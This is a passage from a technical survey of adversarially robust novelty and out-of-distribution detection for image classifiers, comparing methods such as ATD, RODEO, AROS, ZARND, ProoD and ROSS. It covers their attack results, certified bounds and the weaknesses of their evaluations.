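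Their own method is the adversarially trained discriminator, or ATD. It keeps a HAT network as a fixed feature extractor h and trains two small networks on top of it. A generator G turns random numbers z into fake feature vectors, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a feature vector belongs to a familiar image. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

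E over familiar x of log min_δ D(h(x + δ)) + α · E over real outliers x of log(1 − max_δ D(h(x + δ))) + (1 − α) · E over z of log(1 − D(G(z))).

The generator is trained to produce features that D misclassifies as familiar, so it keeps supplying difficult outliers that nobody has to collect. Generating features is also easier than generating whole images. ATD still uses real outliers, again photographs of food, to keep training stable, and perturbs them along with the familiar images. It does not perturb the generated features, because the generator is already trained to make D misclassify them.

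In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues show that the two kinds of perturbation can move the decision boundary in opposite directions. Perturbing the familiar points during training pushed the boundary outwards and left a wide margin around them, while perturbing the outliers pulled it back in. Where familiar points and outliers lie close together, there may not be room for a margin around each.

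With 100 steps of PGD on the discriminator's output at 8/255, ATD gave the following AUROC, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets:

| Familiar data | No attack | Familiar perturbed | Unfamiliar perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 55.3% |

These results were much better than those of earlier defences, the best of which reached 41.5% on CIFAR-10 when both kinds were perturbed. Performance on clean images was moderately lower than without the defence. OpenGAN on features, a similar undefended method, scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10 and 95.8% on CIFAR-100.

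Robustness depended heavily on the feature extractor. Replacing HAT with an ordinary network lowered the AUROC under attack from 69.3% to 2.9%, even though the discriminator still had adversarial training. Keeping HAT but training the discriminator without adversarial training lowered it to 51.1%. We would expect this if a detector can't be much more robust than its feature map.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD for gradient masking by attacking it with perturbations built on seven other models. The most damaging set left the CIFAR-10 AUROC at 86.5%, well above the 69.3% under direct attack. This is some evidence against gradient masking, but each transferred perturbation used only one gradient step, so the test could have missed a subtler problem.

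### Outliers close to the familiar images

Food photographs may be poor stand-ins for many unfamiliar images, so a designer could try to make better ones. In *RODEO*, a method first presented at a conference in 2024, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) began by testing how much the choice of auxiliary images matters. They replaced the auxiliary images in ALOE and ATD, in this case small ImageNet photographs, with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. A CIFAR-10 network then became notably worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack.

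They explain this with a simple model. Familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian centred at 0, unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred at a, and the training outliers a Gaussian centred at a′. A detector trained on familiar inputs and outliers puts its threshold halfway between 0 and a′.

Suppose a = 4 and the attacker can shift any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also lie at 4, the threshold is 2, and the attacker succeeds on 6.7% of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the training outliers lie at 8, the threshold moves to 4. The attacker succeeds on almost no familiar inputs but on 69% of unfamiliar ones, and the robust error rises from 6.7% to 35%.

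The model's results support training on nearby outliers, which also helps when there is no attack. Without an attacker, moving the training outliers from 4 to 8 raises the error from 2.3% to 25%.

Training outliers also need to be varied. In two or more dimensions, outliers that all lie on one side of the familiar data give the detector no information about outliers on the other side. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, with very little noise, the worst-case error can be 50% when the training outliers form a single cluster and zero when they surround the familiar data.

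RODEO makes outliers from the familiar images. For the class "screw", it finds words with similar meanings, such as "nail", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds some noise to a picture of a screw, and an image generator removes the noise while CLIP steers the result towards the new description. Filters remove words and images that are too close to the familiar class. Finally, RODEO trains a classifier to separate familiar images from generated ones, using adversarial training on both. The classifier's probability for the outlier class is the detection score.

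Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, compared RODEO with ATD by attacking each method's detection score with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, perturbing both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Mirzaei was also the lead author of the earlier RODEO paper.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | ATD, no attack | ATD, attack | RODEO, no attack | RODEO, attack |
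|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 37.1% | 75.6% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 87.9% | 39.0% | 83.0% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (Places) | 92.5% | 59.8% | 96.2% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 12.1% | 61.5% | 29.0% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four classes | 49.0% | 32.4% | 79.6% | 62.7% |

Nearby outliers clearly helped when the unfamiliar images came from the remaining classes of the same dataset. They made almost no difference when a CIFAR-10 network had to reject CIFAR-100 images, which is odd because these images also resemble the familiar ones, so nearby outliers should help. The table also shows how much ATD's average of 69.3% depends on its test sets, which included handwritten digits and other images that look nothing like CIFAR-10.

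### Stable dynamics

Mirzaei and Mathis focus on their own detector, AROS, which uses no auxiliary images. They first adversarially train a classifier on familiar images and remove its last layer. To get outliers, they fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, draw random feature vectors from it, and keep only those with a very low likelihood. These fake outliers form a shell around the class clusters.

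The features then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that treats its input as the starting point of a motion. With z(0) = h(x), the layer follows

dz/dt = v(z)

up to time T = 5, where v is a small trained network. A point where v(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a state that starts there stays there. It is stable if states that start nearby remain nearby, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Take the one-dimensional case v(z) = −z, with its equilibrium at 0. A perturbation of size 1 shrinks to e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, by time 5.

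AROS is designed to give familiar features and fake outliers separate stable equilibria. Near an equilibrium, the motion depends on the matrix A of derivatives of v. Nearby states return to the equilibrium if every diagonal entry of A is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the training loss penalises departures from this pattern. One penalty in the published formula has a minus sign that would reward positive diagonal entries, apparently a misprint. A final layer with orthogonal weights separates the two groups and outputs the probability that the image is unfamiliar.

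The theory guarantees only that sufficiently small disturbances of the features will die out. It gives no bound on their size, so it does not guarantee robustness to attacks on the image. The penalties are also summed over all rows of A, so strong rows can hide a weak one. If a perturbation moves the mailbox's features across the boundary between the two regions, the layer's dynamics carry them the rest of the way to the familiar equilibrium.

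The measured robustness is still far higher than that of the other methods. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% under PGD at 8/255, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced it to 78.9%, and an adaptive version reduced it to 76.4%. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 74.3% without an attack and 67.0% under PGD. On ImageNet, with pictures of textures as unfamiliar data, it fell from 78.3% to 69.2% under attack at 4/255.

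On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the FPR95 rose only from 39.3% to 45.2%. AROS averaged 82.0% on clean images across 15 pairs of datasets, about the same as RODEO and ATD but below the best undefended detector's 93.4%.

All these attacks targeted the final score, but there are reasons to suspect they missed perturbations that would have worked. One is that AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under attack when Mirzaei and Mathis replaced its adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 2.9% at the same budget with their discriminator on ordinary features. The added layers in AROS receive only the feature vector and never train on perturbed images, so it is hard to see how they could compensate for features that an attacker can move so freely.

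The stability loss had a similarly large effect. Training the same layers on the same robust features with an ordinary classification loss gave 17.6% under attack instead of 80.1%. A better-placed boundary could account for some of this difference. The other parts mattered less. Using an ordinary final layer gave 67.3%, and making the fake outliers from plain random noise gave 76.5%.

Stable dynamics may also hide the gradient, because a motion that shrinks every nearby disturbance also shrinks the effect of each pixel on the score. In the example above, the gradient becomes 148 times smaller. If the motion were ten times faster, the gradient would shrink by a factor of about 10²², and numerical errors in solving the equation could easily be larger than what remains. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone does not stop it, but these errors could flip the sign.

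An independent test of SODEF, the classifier from which AROS takes its stability loss, adds to the doubt. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, 2021) introduced SODEF, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) tested it with a TRADES-trained network as its feature extractor. The attack perturbed images to fool the original TRADES classifier, without using the differential equation, and then passed them to SODEF. SODEF was less robust than the TRADES classifier on its own.

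Mirzaei and Mathis, by contrast, measured a large benefit when they used SODEF as a novelty detector. With the OpenMax score, SODEF's AUROC under PGD was 65.3%, compared with 27.8% for plain adversarial training. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but attacking through the differential equation may have made SODEF look more robust than it is.

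Some evidence points the other way. AutoAttack normally includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Mirzaei and Mathis also transferred perturbations from other networks at 16/255, and these did less damage than direct PGD, as expected. But Square Attack searches using changes in the score, so a nearly flat score also hinders it, and perturbations made for other networks are not tailored to AROS's features.

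A more telling test would copy the one used on SODEF. The attacker would run PGD on the feature extractor alone to match the features of a familiar image that AROS accepts, then pass the result through the rest of the detector. If the match is close enough, AROS has to accept the image, whatever the detector's dynamics. Until someone runs such an attack, the 80.1% is best read as an upper estimate.

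### A smoother loss and a nearest-neighbour score

Li and colleagues' 2025 defence also avoids auxiliary outliers. It trains one branch of the network to cluster unit-length features tightly around a centre for each class and to keep the centres apart, much as neural collapse does. A second branch uses hyperbolic geometry, which suits hierarchical data. At test time, the detector measures the distance from an image's feature vector to its k-th nearest training feature.

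Adversarial training tends to produce a rugged loss, which small changes to the network's weights can raise sharply. Li and colleagues therefore use sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, this method finds the small weight change that raises the loss most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. The team generates the training perturbations with Jitter, an attack on the classifier that rescales the class scores and adds random noise.

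The reported results hardly change under attack. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered the AUROC from 95.8% to 94.7% and raised the FPR95 from 22.5% to 28.7%. The meaning of these figures depends on what PGD was optimising, which was probably the class prediction, as in the tests that Li and colleagues ran on undefended detectors.

Several results for the defended detectors point the same way:

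- On CIFAR-100, their detector's AUROC was 87.3% without an attack and 88.1% under PGD. An attack that was successfully driving the scores the wrong way should not improve detection.
- For ATD on CIFAR-100, the FAB attack left both the AUROC and the FPR95 exactly where they were on clean images, to two decimal places.
- Their PGD left ATOM with an AUROC of 72.6% on CIFAR-10. When Mirzaei and Mathis attacked ATOM's detection score at the same budget, it got between 1.0% and 5.6% on three scene datasets that Li and colleagues also used.

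Li and colleagues also tested what they call adaptive attacks, including a version of PGD with up to 1,000 steps, and the AUROC stayed above 93%. But this version adapts only the step size, not the attack's objective. Against ATD, 100 steps of it did less damage than ten steps of ordinary PGD, which is another sign that the attack was not targeting the detector's score.

The 94.7% AUROC under PGD probably describes how the detector behaves when someone attacks the classifier. It doesn't reliably indicate whether an attacker could move a mailbox's features next to those of the stop signs. The experiments that removed parts of the method have the same limitation, but they show where the measured gain came from. Without the Jitter perturbations, the AUROC under PGD was 78.7%. Without sharpness-aware minimisation, it was still 94.7%, and only the FPR95 got slightly worse, at 30.9%. When PGD perturbations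 replaced the Jitter ones in training, the AUROC dropped to 60.3% even on clean images.

### Novelty detection without class labels

Some detectors have to work without class labels. In one-class novelty detection, for example, a factory may have thousands of photographs of defect-free screws and want to flag anything else. The detector makes no class prediction, so an attacker has to target the novelty score.

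*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) introduced PrincipaLS, one of the first defences for this setting. It restricts a detector's internal representation to principal directions learned from familiar data, which should remove much of a perturbation. The paper reports consistent improvements across seven detectors, eight kinds of attack and five datasets.

A later comparison in *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) was less favorable to PrincipaLS. It tested the method on CIFAR-10, treating each class in turn as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. The average AUROC was 57.7% without an attack and 33.2% under PGD at 4/255. PrincipaLS did much better on handwritten digits, with 97.3% and 83.1%.

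Their own detector, ZARND, needs no training on the familiar data. It takes a ResNet-18 that someone has already adversarially trained on ImageNet, stores the features of the familiar images, and adds up the distances from a new image to its k nearest stored features:

S(x) = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k.

This score is close to the one Li and colleagues use, but here the attack targeted it directly. PGD followed the gradient of S for 100 steps, raising S for familiar images and lowering it for unfamiliar ones. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet features under that attack, again with one class familiar at a time for the first four datasets. The attack budget was 4/255 for those four datasets and 2/255 for the larger medical and industrial images.

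| Dataset | Ordinary features, no attack | Ordinary features, attack | Robust features, no attack | Robust features, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 62.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.7% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Head CT scans | 90.9% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| MVTecAD (industrial defects) | 74.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 30.1% |

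Both halves of the table use the same score, so the whole difference comes from the features. With ordinary features, the attack reversed the ranking completely. Robust features lowered detection performance on clean CIFAR images by about 4 or 5 points but made the attack much less effective. Scoring the same robust features with a mixture of Gaussians gave 62.7% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with nearest neighbours.

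AutoAttack reduced ZARND's result on CIFAR-10 only slightly further, to 60.6%. Mirzaei and colleagues used a single random start for PGD, and the set of nearest neighbours can change between steps, so a more careful attack might lower the result more.

When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were familiar, ZARND could not reliably detect similar photographs under attack. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC fell from 76.6% to 40.2% under an attack that was still limited to 4/255. With handwritten digits, it fell from 99.4% to 95.2%. This doesn't prove that Li and colleagues' detector would fail, since they trained theirs on the familiar classes and tested it on other datasets. But it shows how much damage PGD can do when it targets a nearest-neighbour score directly, even with robust features and half the budget.

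The industrial defects were the hardest case. PatchCore, a detector that compares small image patches, scored 99.6% on them without an attack and 7.2% with one, and no method in the comparison scored above 38.5% under attack. A scratch on a screw may be little bigger than the perturbation, so features that don't respond to small changes in the image are liable not to respond to the scratch either.

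## Smoothing and guaranteed bounds

The robustness figures for adversarially trained detectors all depend on the attacks used to measure them. To guarantee robustness, a defender has to prove that no change to the image within the attack budget will get it accepted.

The highest score an attacker could reach from an unfamiliar image x lies between two numbers that researchers can compute:

score found by an attack ≤ max of s(x + δ) over all δ in B(x, ε) ≤ proven upper bound.

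Suppose an attack raises the score of an unfamiliar image, such as a mailbox, to 0.6, and a proof shows that no attack within the budget can raise it above 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector is certain to reject the mailbox. With a threshold of 0.65, it is unknown whether a stronger attack within the budget could get the mailbox accepted. Using the attacked scores for all unfamiliar images gives the AUROC under attack, and using the proven upper bounds gives the guaranteed AUROC. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two.

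The difference can be large. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked a published ATOM network in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Its designers had trained it on CIFAR-100 to withstand changes of 8/255 and reported near-perfect results. A stronger attack on images of house numbers, with a budget of only 0.01 (about 2.6/255), reduced its AUROC from 93.6% to 0.2%, a weakness the original tests had not revealed. Meinke and colleagues also trained their own network with the same method, and it kept an AUROC of 67.0%, so ATOM does not always fail this badly.

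### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives a proven upper bound using little compute. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, and passes these ranges from layer to layer.

Take a network with two pixels, x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.4, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x_1 − x_2), b = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 0.5).

The score is a + b, which is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, x_1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x_2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x_1 − x_2 is largest when x_1 is high and x_2 is low, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and a lies between 0 and 0.3. In the same way, b lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

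This is a valid bound, but the true maximum is only 0.7. The attacker has to darken the second pixel to raise a to 0.3, but brighten it to raise b to 0.6. The interval method treats the two neurons separately, so it doesn't account for this conflict. With a threshold of 0.8, no attack could succeed, but interval bounds couldn't prove it.

A layer with weight matrix W, constants b and activation function σ follows the same rule. Let W₊ contain only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. If l and u are the lower and upper limits of the layer's inputs, the new limits are

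upper = σ(W₊u + W₋l + b), lower = σ(W₊l + W₋u + b).

The calculation takes little more work than running the network normally. But every layer can loosen the bounds, so they are useless for ordinary deep networks. A defender has to train the network to keep them narrow.

### Capping the confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks this way in their method, GOOD. Their detection score is the largest softmax probability, so they need to show that the network cannot become confident on any input close to an unfamiliar image.

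Interval bounds give a limit D_kl on how far the score of class k can rise above the score of class l within the budget. The probability of class k then cannot exceed

1 / (e^(−D_k1) + e^(−D_k2) + … + e^(−D_kC)), with D_kk = 0.

With ten classes, if no class's logit can lead another's by more than 0.5, the confidence stays below 15.5%. If leads of up to 5 are possible, the cap is 94%, which is nearly worthless. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown a photograph of a chimpanzee, and its confidence was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% at a budget of 0.01.

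Training lowers the largest D_kl on a big collection of auxiliary outliers while teaching the network to classify familiar images. At first these limits can be thousands of times larger than they need to be, so Bitterwolf and colleagues use their logarithm in the loss and increase the budget gradually. For CIFAR-10, they applied the worst-case loss only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch, because the outlier collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered confidence on familiar images.

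The table shows the AUROC for one version of GOOD per dataset. Only the unfamiliar images could be perturbed.

| Familiar data | Budget | Accuracy | Unfamiliar data | No attack | Attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 98.7% | CIFAR-10 in grey | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.03 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
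| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

Telling digits from photographs is practically solved, even when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Detectors have hardly any guarantee when the task is telling digits from letters. The attack left an AUROC of 53.8%, so the true worst case is at most that and could be much lower. Some letters look exactly like digits, and an attacker with this budget can alter the others a great deal.

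Networks trained with GOOD were about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as ordinarily trained networks of the same design. But interval bounds work best on fairly shallow networks, and a deeper, ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 95%. When Meinke and colleagues tried the GOOD training code on CIFAR-100, the resulting classifiers had less than 25% accuracy.

### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

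Meinke and colleagues avoid this loss by dividing the work between two networks. A small discriminator of five layers estimates the probability q(x) that the image is familiar, and only this network needs interval bounds. A normal deep classifier gives the class probabilities p(y|x). The combined method, ProoD, outputs

P(y|x) = q(x) · p(y|x) + (1 − q(x)) / C.

If the discriminator is sure that the image is unfamiliar, every class gets the same probability. Since p(y|x) can never exceed 1, a cap on q also caps the final confidence:

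max P ≤ 1/C + (1 − 1/C) · max q.

Suppose there are ten classes and interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 for every allowed change to the mailbox. The final confidence then stays below 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 28%, even if the attacker raises the classifier's own confidence in "stop sign" to 100%.

The discriminator's training loss treats the two kinds of image differently. If g is its output before conversion to a probability and ḡ is the interval upper bound on g, the loss is

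E over familiar x of log(1 + e^(−g(x))) + E over auxiliary outliers x of log(1 + e^(ḡ(x))).

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator on familiar images as they are and on outliers at their worst case. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier through the combined output. They also raise g by a constant, which improves detection on clean images but weakens the guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, the combined model classified 95.0% of images correctly, the same as an ordinary network. The table shows how well the combined model detected unfamiliar images at a budget of 0.01.

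| Unfamiliar data | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | AUROC, guaranteed | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 48.0% | 99.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 100% | 59.7% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Smooth random patterns | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 0.0% | 100% |

The guaranteed AUROC is never more than 1.4 points below the AUROC under attack, so the attack on this detector was close to the strongest possible, and a better proof could raise the guarantee only slightly. The same attack reduced the AUROC of a network with ordinary outlier exposure to 0.9% on CIFAR-100 images.

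But the guarantee is too weak to protect a system in use. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the attack got at least 98.7% of unfamiliar images accepted. Because these attacks succeeded, the weakness is in the detector, not the proof. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, can give useful bounds on the false acceptance rate.

Similarity to the familiar data does not fully explain which guarantees are weak. CIFAR-100 photographs had a lower guarantee than classrooms, as expected, but random patterns had the lowest. On CIFAR-10, GOOD's guarantee was also lower for house numbers (38.0%) than for the more similar CIFAR-100 images (42.3%).

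Guarantees were weaker, between 9.0% and 22.5%, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. On larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, they ranged from 52.7% to 67.4%. The CIFAR-10 guarantee held up fairly well at a budget of 8/255, although the discriminator was not trained for that budget. Against CIFAR-100 images, it fell from 46.1% to 39.2%.

Both GOOD and ProoD protect only against outlier attacks, so an attacker can still get a real stop sign rejected. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out protection against this because robustness on familiar images reduces accuracy. But they showed that their discriminator can be combined with an adversarially trained classifier without changing the classifier's predictions, since mixing in equal probabilities for every class never changes which class is most likely.

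### From confidence to feature distance

These guarantees apply to confidence, not distance to the class means, so they do not cover the geometric scores. Interval bounds could in principle cover a nearest-mean detector. If each feature h_i stays between l_i and u_i, the feature vector stays inside a box, so ‖h(x + δ) − μ_k‖ is at least the distance from μ_k to the nearest point of the box.

The mailbox in the three-class example has features (0.3, 0.1, 0.4). If the budget can change each feature by at most 0.1, the point nearest to μ_1 in the resulting box is (0.4, 0, 0.3), at a distance of 0.67. The other means are farther away, so a detector that accepts distances up to 0.1 is certain to reject the mailbox. If each feature can change by 0.7, the box contains μ_1 and the guarantee is lost. An ordinary network would probably have this problem, so a defender would again need to train the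 network for narrow ranges, which neither GOOD nor ProoD attempts.

### Averaging over noise

Smoothing offers guarantees without special training. The detector scores many copies of the image, each with its own random Gaussian noise, and combines the scores. If an attacker shifts the image by much less than the noise does, the noisy copies of the original and altered images have nearly the same distribution, so the combined score can't change much.

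Smoothing guarantees usually cover perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length, rather than up to a certain change in each pixel. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only a ball around the image, although researchers have developed other kinds of noise that certify other shapes.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, do this with the softmax probabilities. These lie between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of length R can change their average by at most √(2/π) · R/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. If the averaged confidence p is above 50%, they derive the cap

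confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) for all perturbations shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The cap is 65% for p = 55% and 192% for p = 90%, but a cap of 100% or more has no effect. The cap is below 100% only if p is below about 66%.

Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 for their detector, DISTRO, with σ = 0.12. This figure is not a worst case in the sense used for GOOD and ProoD. Images with an averaged confidence of 50% or less have no cap, but the calculation gives them a score of zero, as if they were certain to be rejected. The permitted perturbation also differs from image to image, and the calculation uses the cap for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Franco and colleagues warn against comparing the figure with per-pixel guarantees.

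DISTRO also has a per-pixel guarantee, from ProoD's discriminator. It adds a diffusion model, an image generator used here to remove noise, in front of ProoD's classifier. At a budget of 0.01, this raised the average AUROC under attack from 64.2% to 83.2%, while the guaranteed AUROC stayed at about 59.5%. Franco and colleagues note that the randomness of diffusion makes gradients less reliable and standard attacks less effective, so some or all of the improvement may reflect a weaker attack rather than a more robust detector. In a second comparison, with all methods retrained on the same type of network, the increase was smaller, from 64.6% to 71.7%.

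### Median smoothing

Averages work less well for geometric scores. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so a few extreme noisy copies can dominate the average, and no useful bound follows. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, solve this by taking the median. Their guarantee holds for any numerical score, including a distance to class means or nearest neighbours:

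If ‖δ‖ < R, the median score around x + δ lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the noisy scores around x.

With σ = 0.1 and R = 0.05, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose 69% of the noisy copies of the mailbox score below the threshold. Shifting the image by 0.05 can push some of those scores above the threshold, but the noise distributions before and after the shift overlap enough that at least 50% of the copies still score below it. The median therefore stays below the threshold, and the detector rejects the mailbox.

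The difficulty is the size of R. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a length of 0.05 allows the attacker to change one colour value by about 13 levels, or all 3,072 values by less than a quarter of a level each. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of

√3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

With σ = 0.1, R/σ is about 17. The guarantee only places the median between two extreme quantiles. A detector would need more than 10⁶⁰ noisy copies to estimate them, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

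Guaranteeing a bound is difficult even for a perturbation of 1/255. Its length is 0.22, so the upper limit is roughly the 98.5th percentile of the noisy scores. With 25 noisy copies, the highest score has only a 31% chance of exceeding that percentile. The detector would need about 460 copies to be 99.9% sure of having a valid upper limit, and for most unfamiliar images the highest of 460 scores may well be above the threshold.

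Chiang and colleagues tested their method on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture, not on novelty detectors. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image, σ = 0.25 and R = 0.36. Smoothing lowered average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, from 48.7% to 32.0%. The guaranteed average precision was 4.2%. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1 percentage points, so the guarantee may be far too pessimistic, or the attack too weak.

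### ROSS

Stoica and colleagues use median smoothing without computing a guarantee. Their detector, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an image with σ = 0.1 and applies an existing detection score to each. It then computes the median score M and the median absolute deviation m, the typical distance of the scores from M.

They expect the score of an unfamiliar image to vary more under noise, so a small m should be a sign of familiarity. But some unfamiliar images have scores that are steadily low, and rewarding those for stability would be a mistake. ROSS therefore gives a bonus only if M exceeds T, the value that 95% of familiar validation images exceed:

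ROSS = min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) · (1 + λ/m), with λ = 0.05.

Let T = 0.6. An image with M = 0.9 and m = 0.01 scores 0.6 + 0.3 · 6 = 2.4. If m is 0.1 instead, it scores 1.05. An image with M = 0.5 scores 0.5 however stable it is.

The bonus never moves an image across T, so if a defender uses T as the threshold, ROSS accepts exactly the same images as the median alone, and stability affects only their ranking. Stoica and colleagues still report a lower FPR95 for ROSS than for the median (45.8% against 53.8%) on clean CIFAR-10 images with GEN, a score based on the softmax probabilities. The difference probably arises because the test threshold is not exactly T.

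The assumption about stability also fails on some datasets. Stability alone, used with GEN, gave an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, so unfamiliar images were usually the more stable ones on those last two datasets. ROSS and the plain median both scored 69.8% on clean CIFAR-100 images, so any gain in robustness on that dataset likely comes from the smoothing.

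The table shows the AUROC of ROSS applied to fDBD.

| Familiar data | Perturbed images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar | 81.0% | 74.3% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 64.5% | 57.1% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar | 65.4% | 58.5% | 44.7% |

The same attacks at 8/255 had reduced plain fDBD on CIFAR-10 to 35.5% and 17.9%. Unlike PRO, ROSS does about equally well in both directions. Without an attack, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 86.6%. With the 95% threshold, it still accepted 82% of unfamiliar images perturbed at 8/255. Because a graphics card can process the noisy copies together, ROSS with softmax confidence took about 1.2 times as long per image as softmax confidence alone.

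Choosing the amount of noise involves a trade-off, which Stoica and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with the GEN score. The last column gives R/σ for a full change of 8/255.

| Noise σ | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outlier attack at 8/255 | R/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 70 |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% | 7 |

Noise at σ = 0.25 already ruins detection on clean images. R/σ is still far too high at that level for a useful guarantee, and adding more noise won't solve the problem.

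The evidence for ROSS's robustness therefore comes from attacks, but the main tests attacked the underlying score, such as fDBD, rather than ROSS itself. They followed that score's gradient on the image without noise. ROSS scores noisy copies of the image, in which the noise typically changes each colour value by about three times the attacker's limit of 8/255. A perturbation that works on the clean image may lose much of its effect on these copies.

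Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 that targets ROSS and averages over the noise, using five noisy copies. It did less damage than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher and the FPR95 about 7 points lower. They argue that averaging gives an attack no advantage when the noise is as weak as σ = 0.1, because the gradient on the clean image is more precise. They also argue that ROSS does not cause gradient masking.

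A less favourable explanation is that the adaptive attack was poorly designed. An attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the perturbations from the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. This one evidently missed perturbations that the ordinary attack had found. The median may be part of the reason, since its gradient comes only from the middle-scoring copy of the five and changes whenever a different copy becomes the middle one. An attacker could get a steadier gradient by raising the average score over many noisy copies instead, and could start from the images that the ordinary attack found.

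Attacks that don't use gradients could help settle the question. Stoica and colleagues report that such attacks could not reliably fool ROSS at budgets up to 8/255 and needed much larger perturbations, but they give no figures. ROSS's scores also change randomly from one query to the next, which makes these attacks harder, so their failure is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for a detector without noise.
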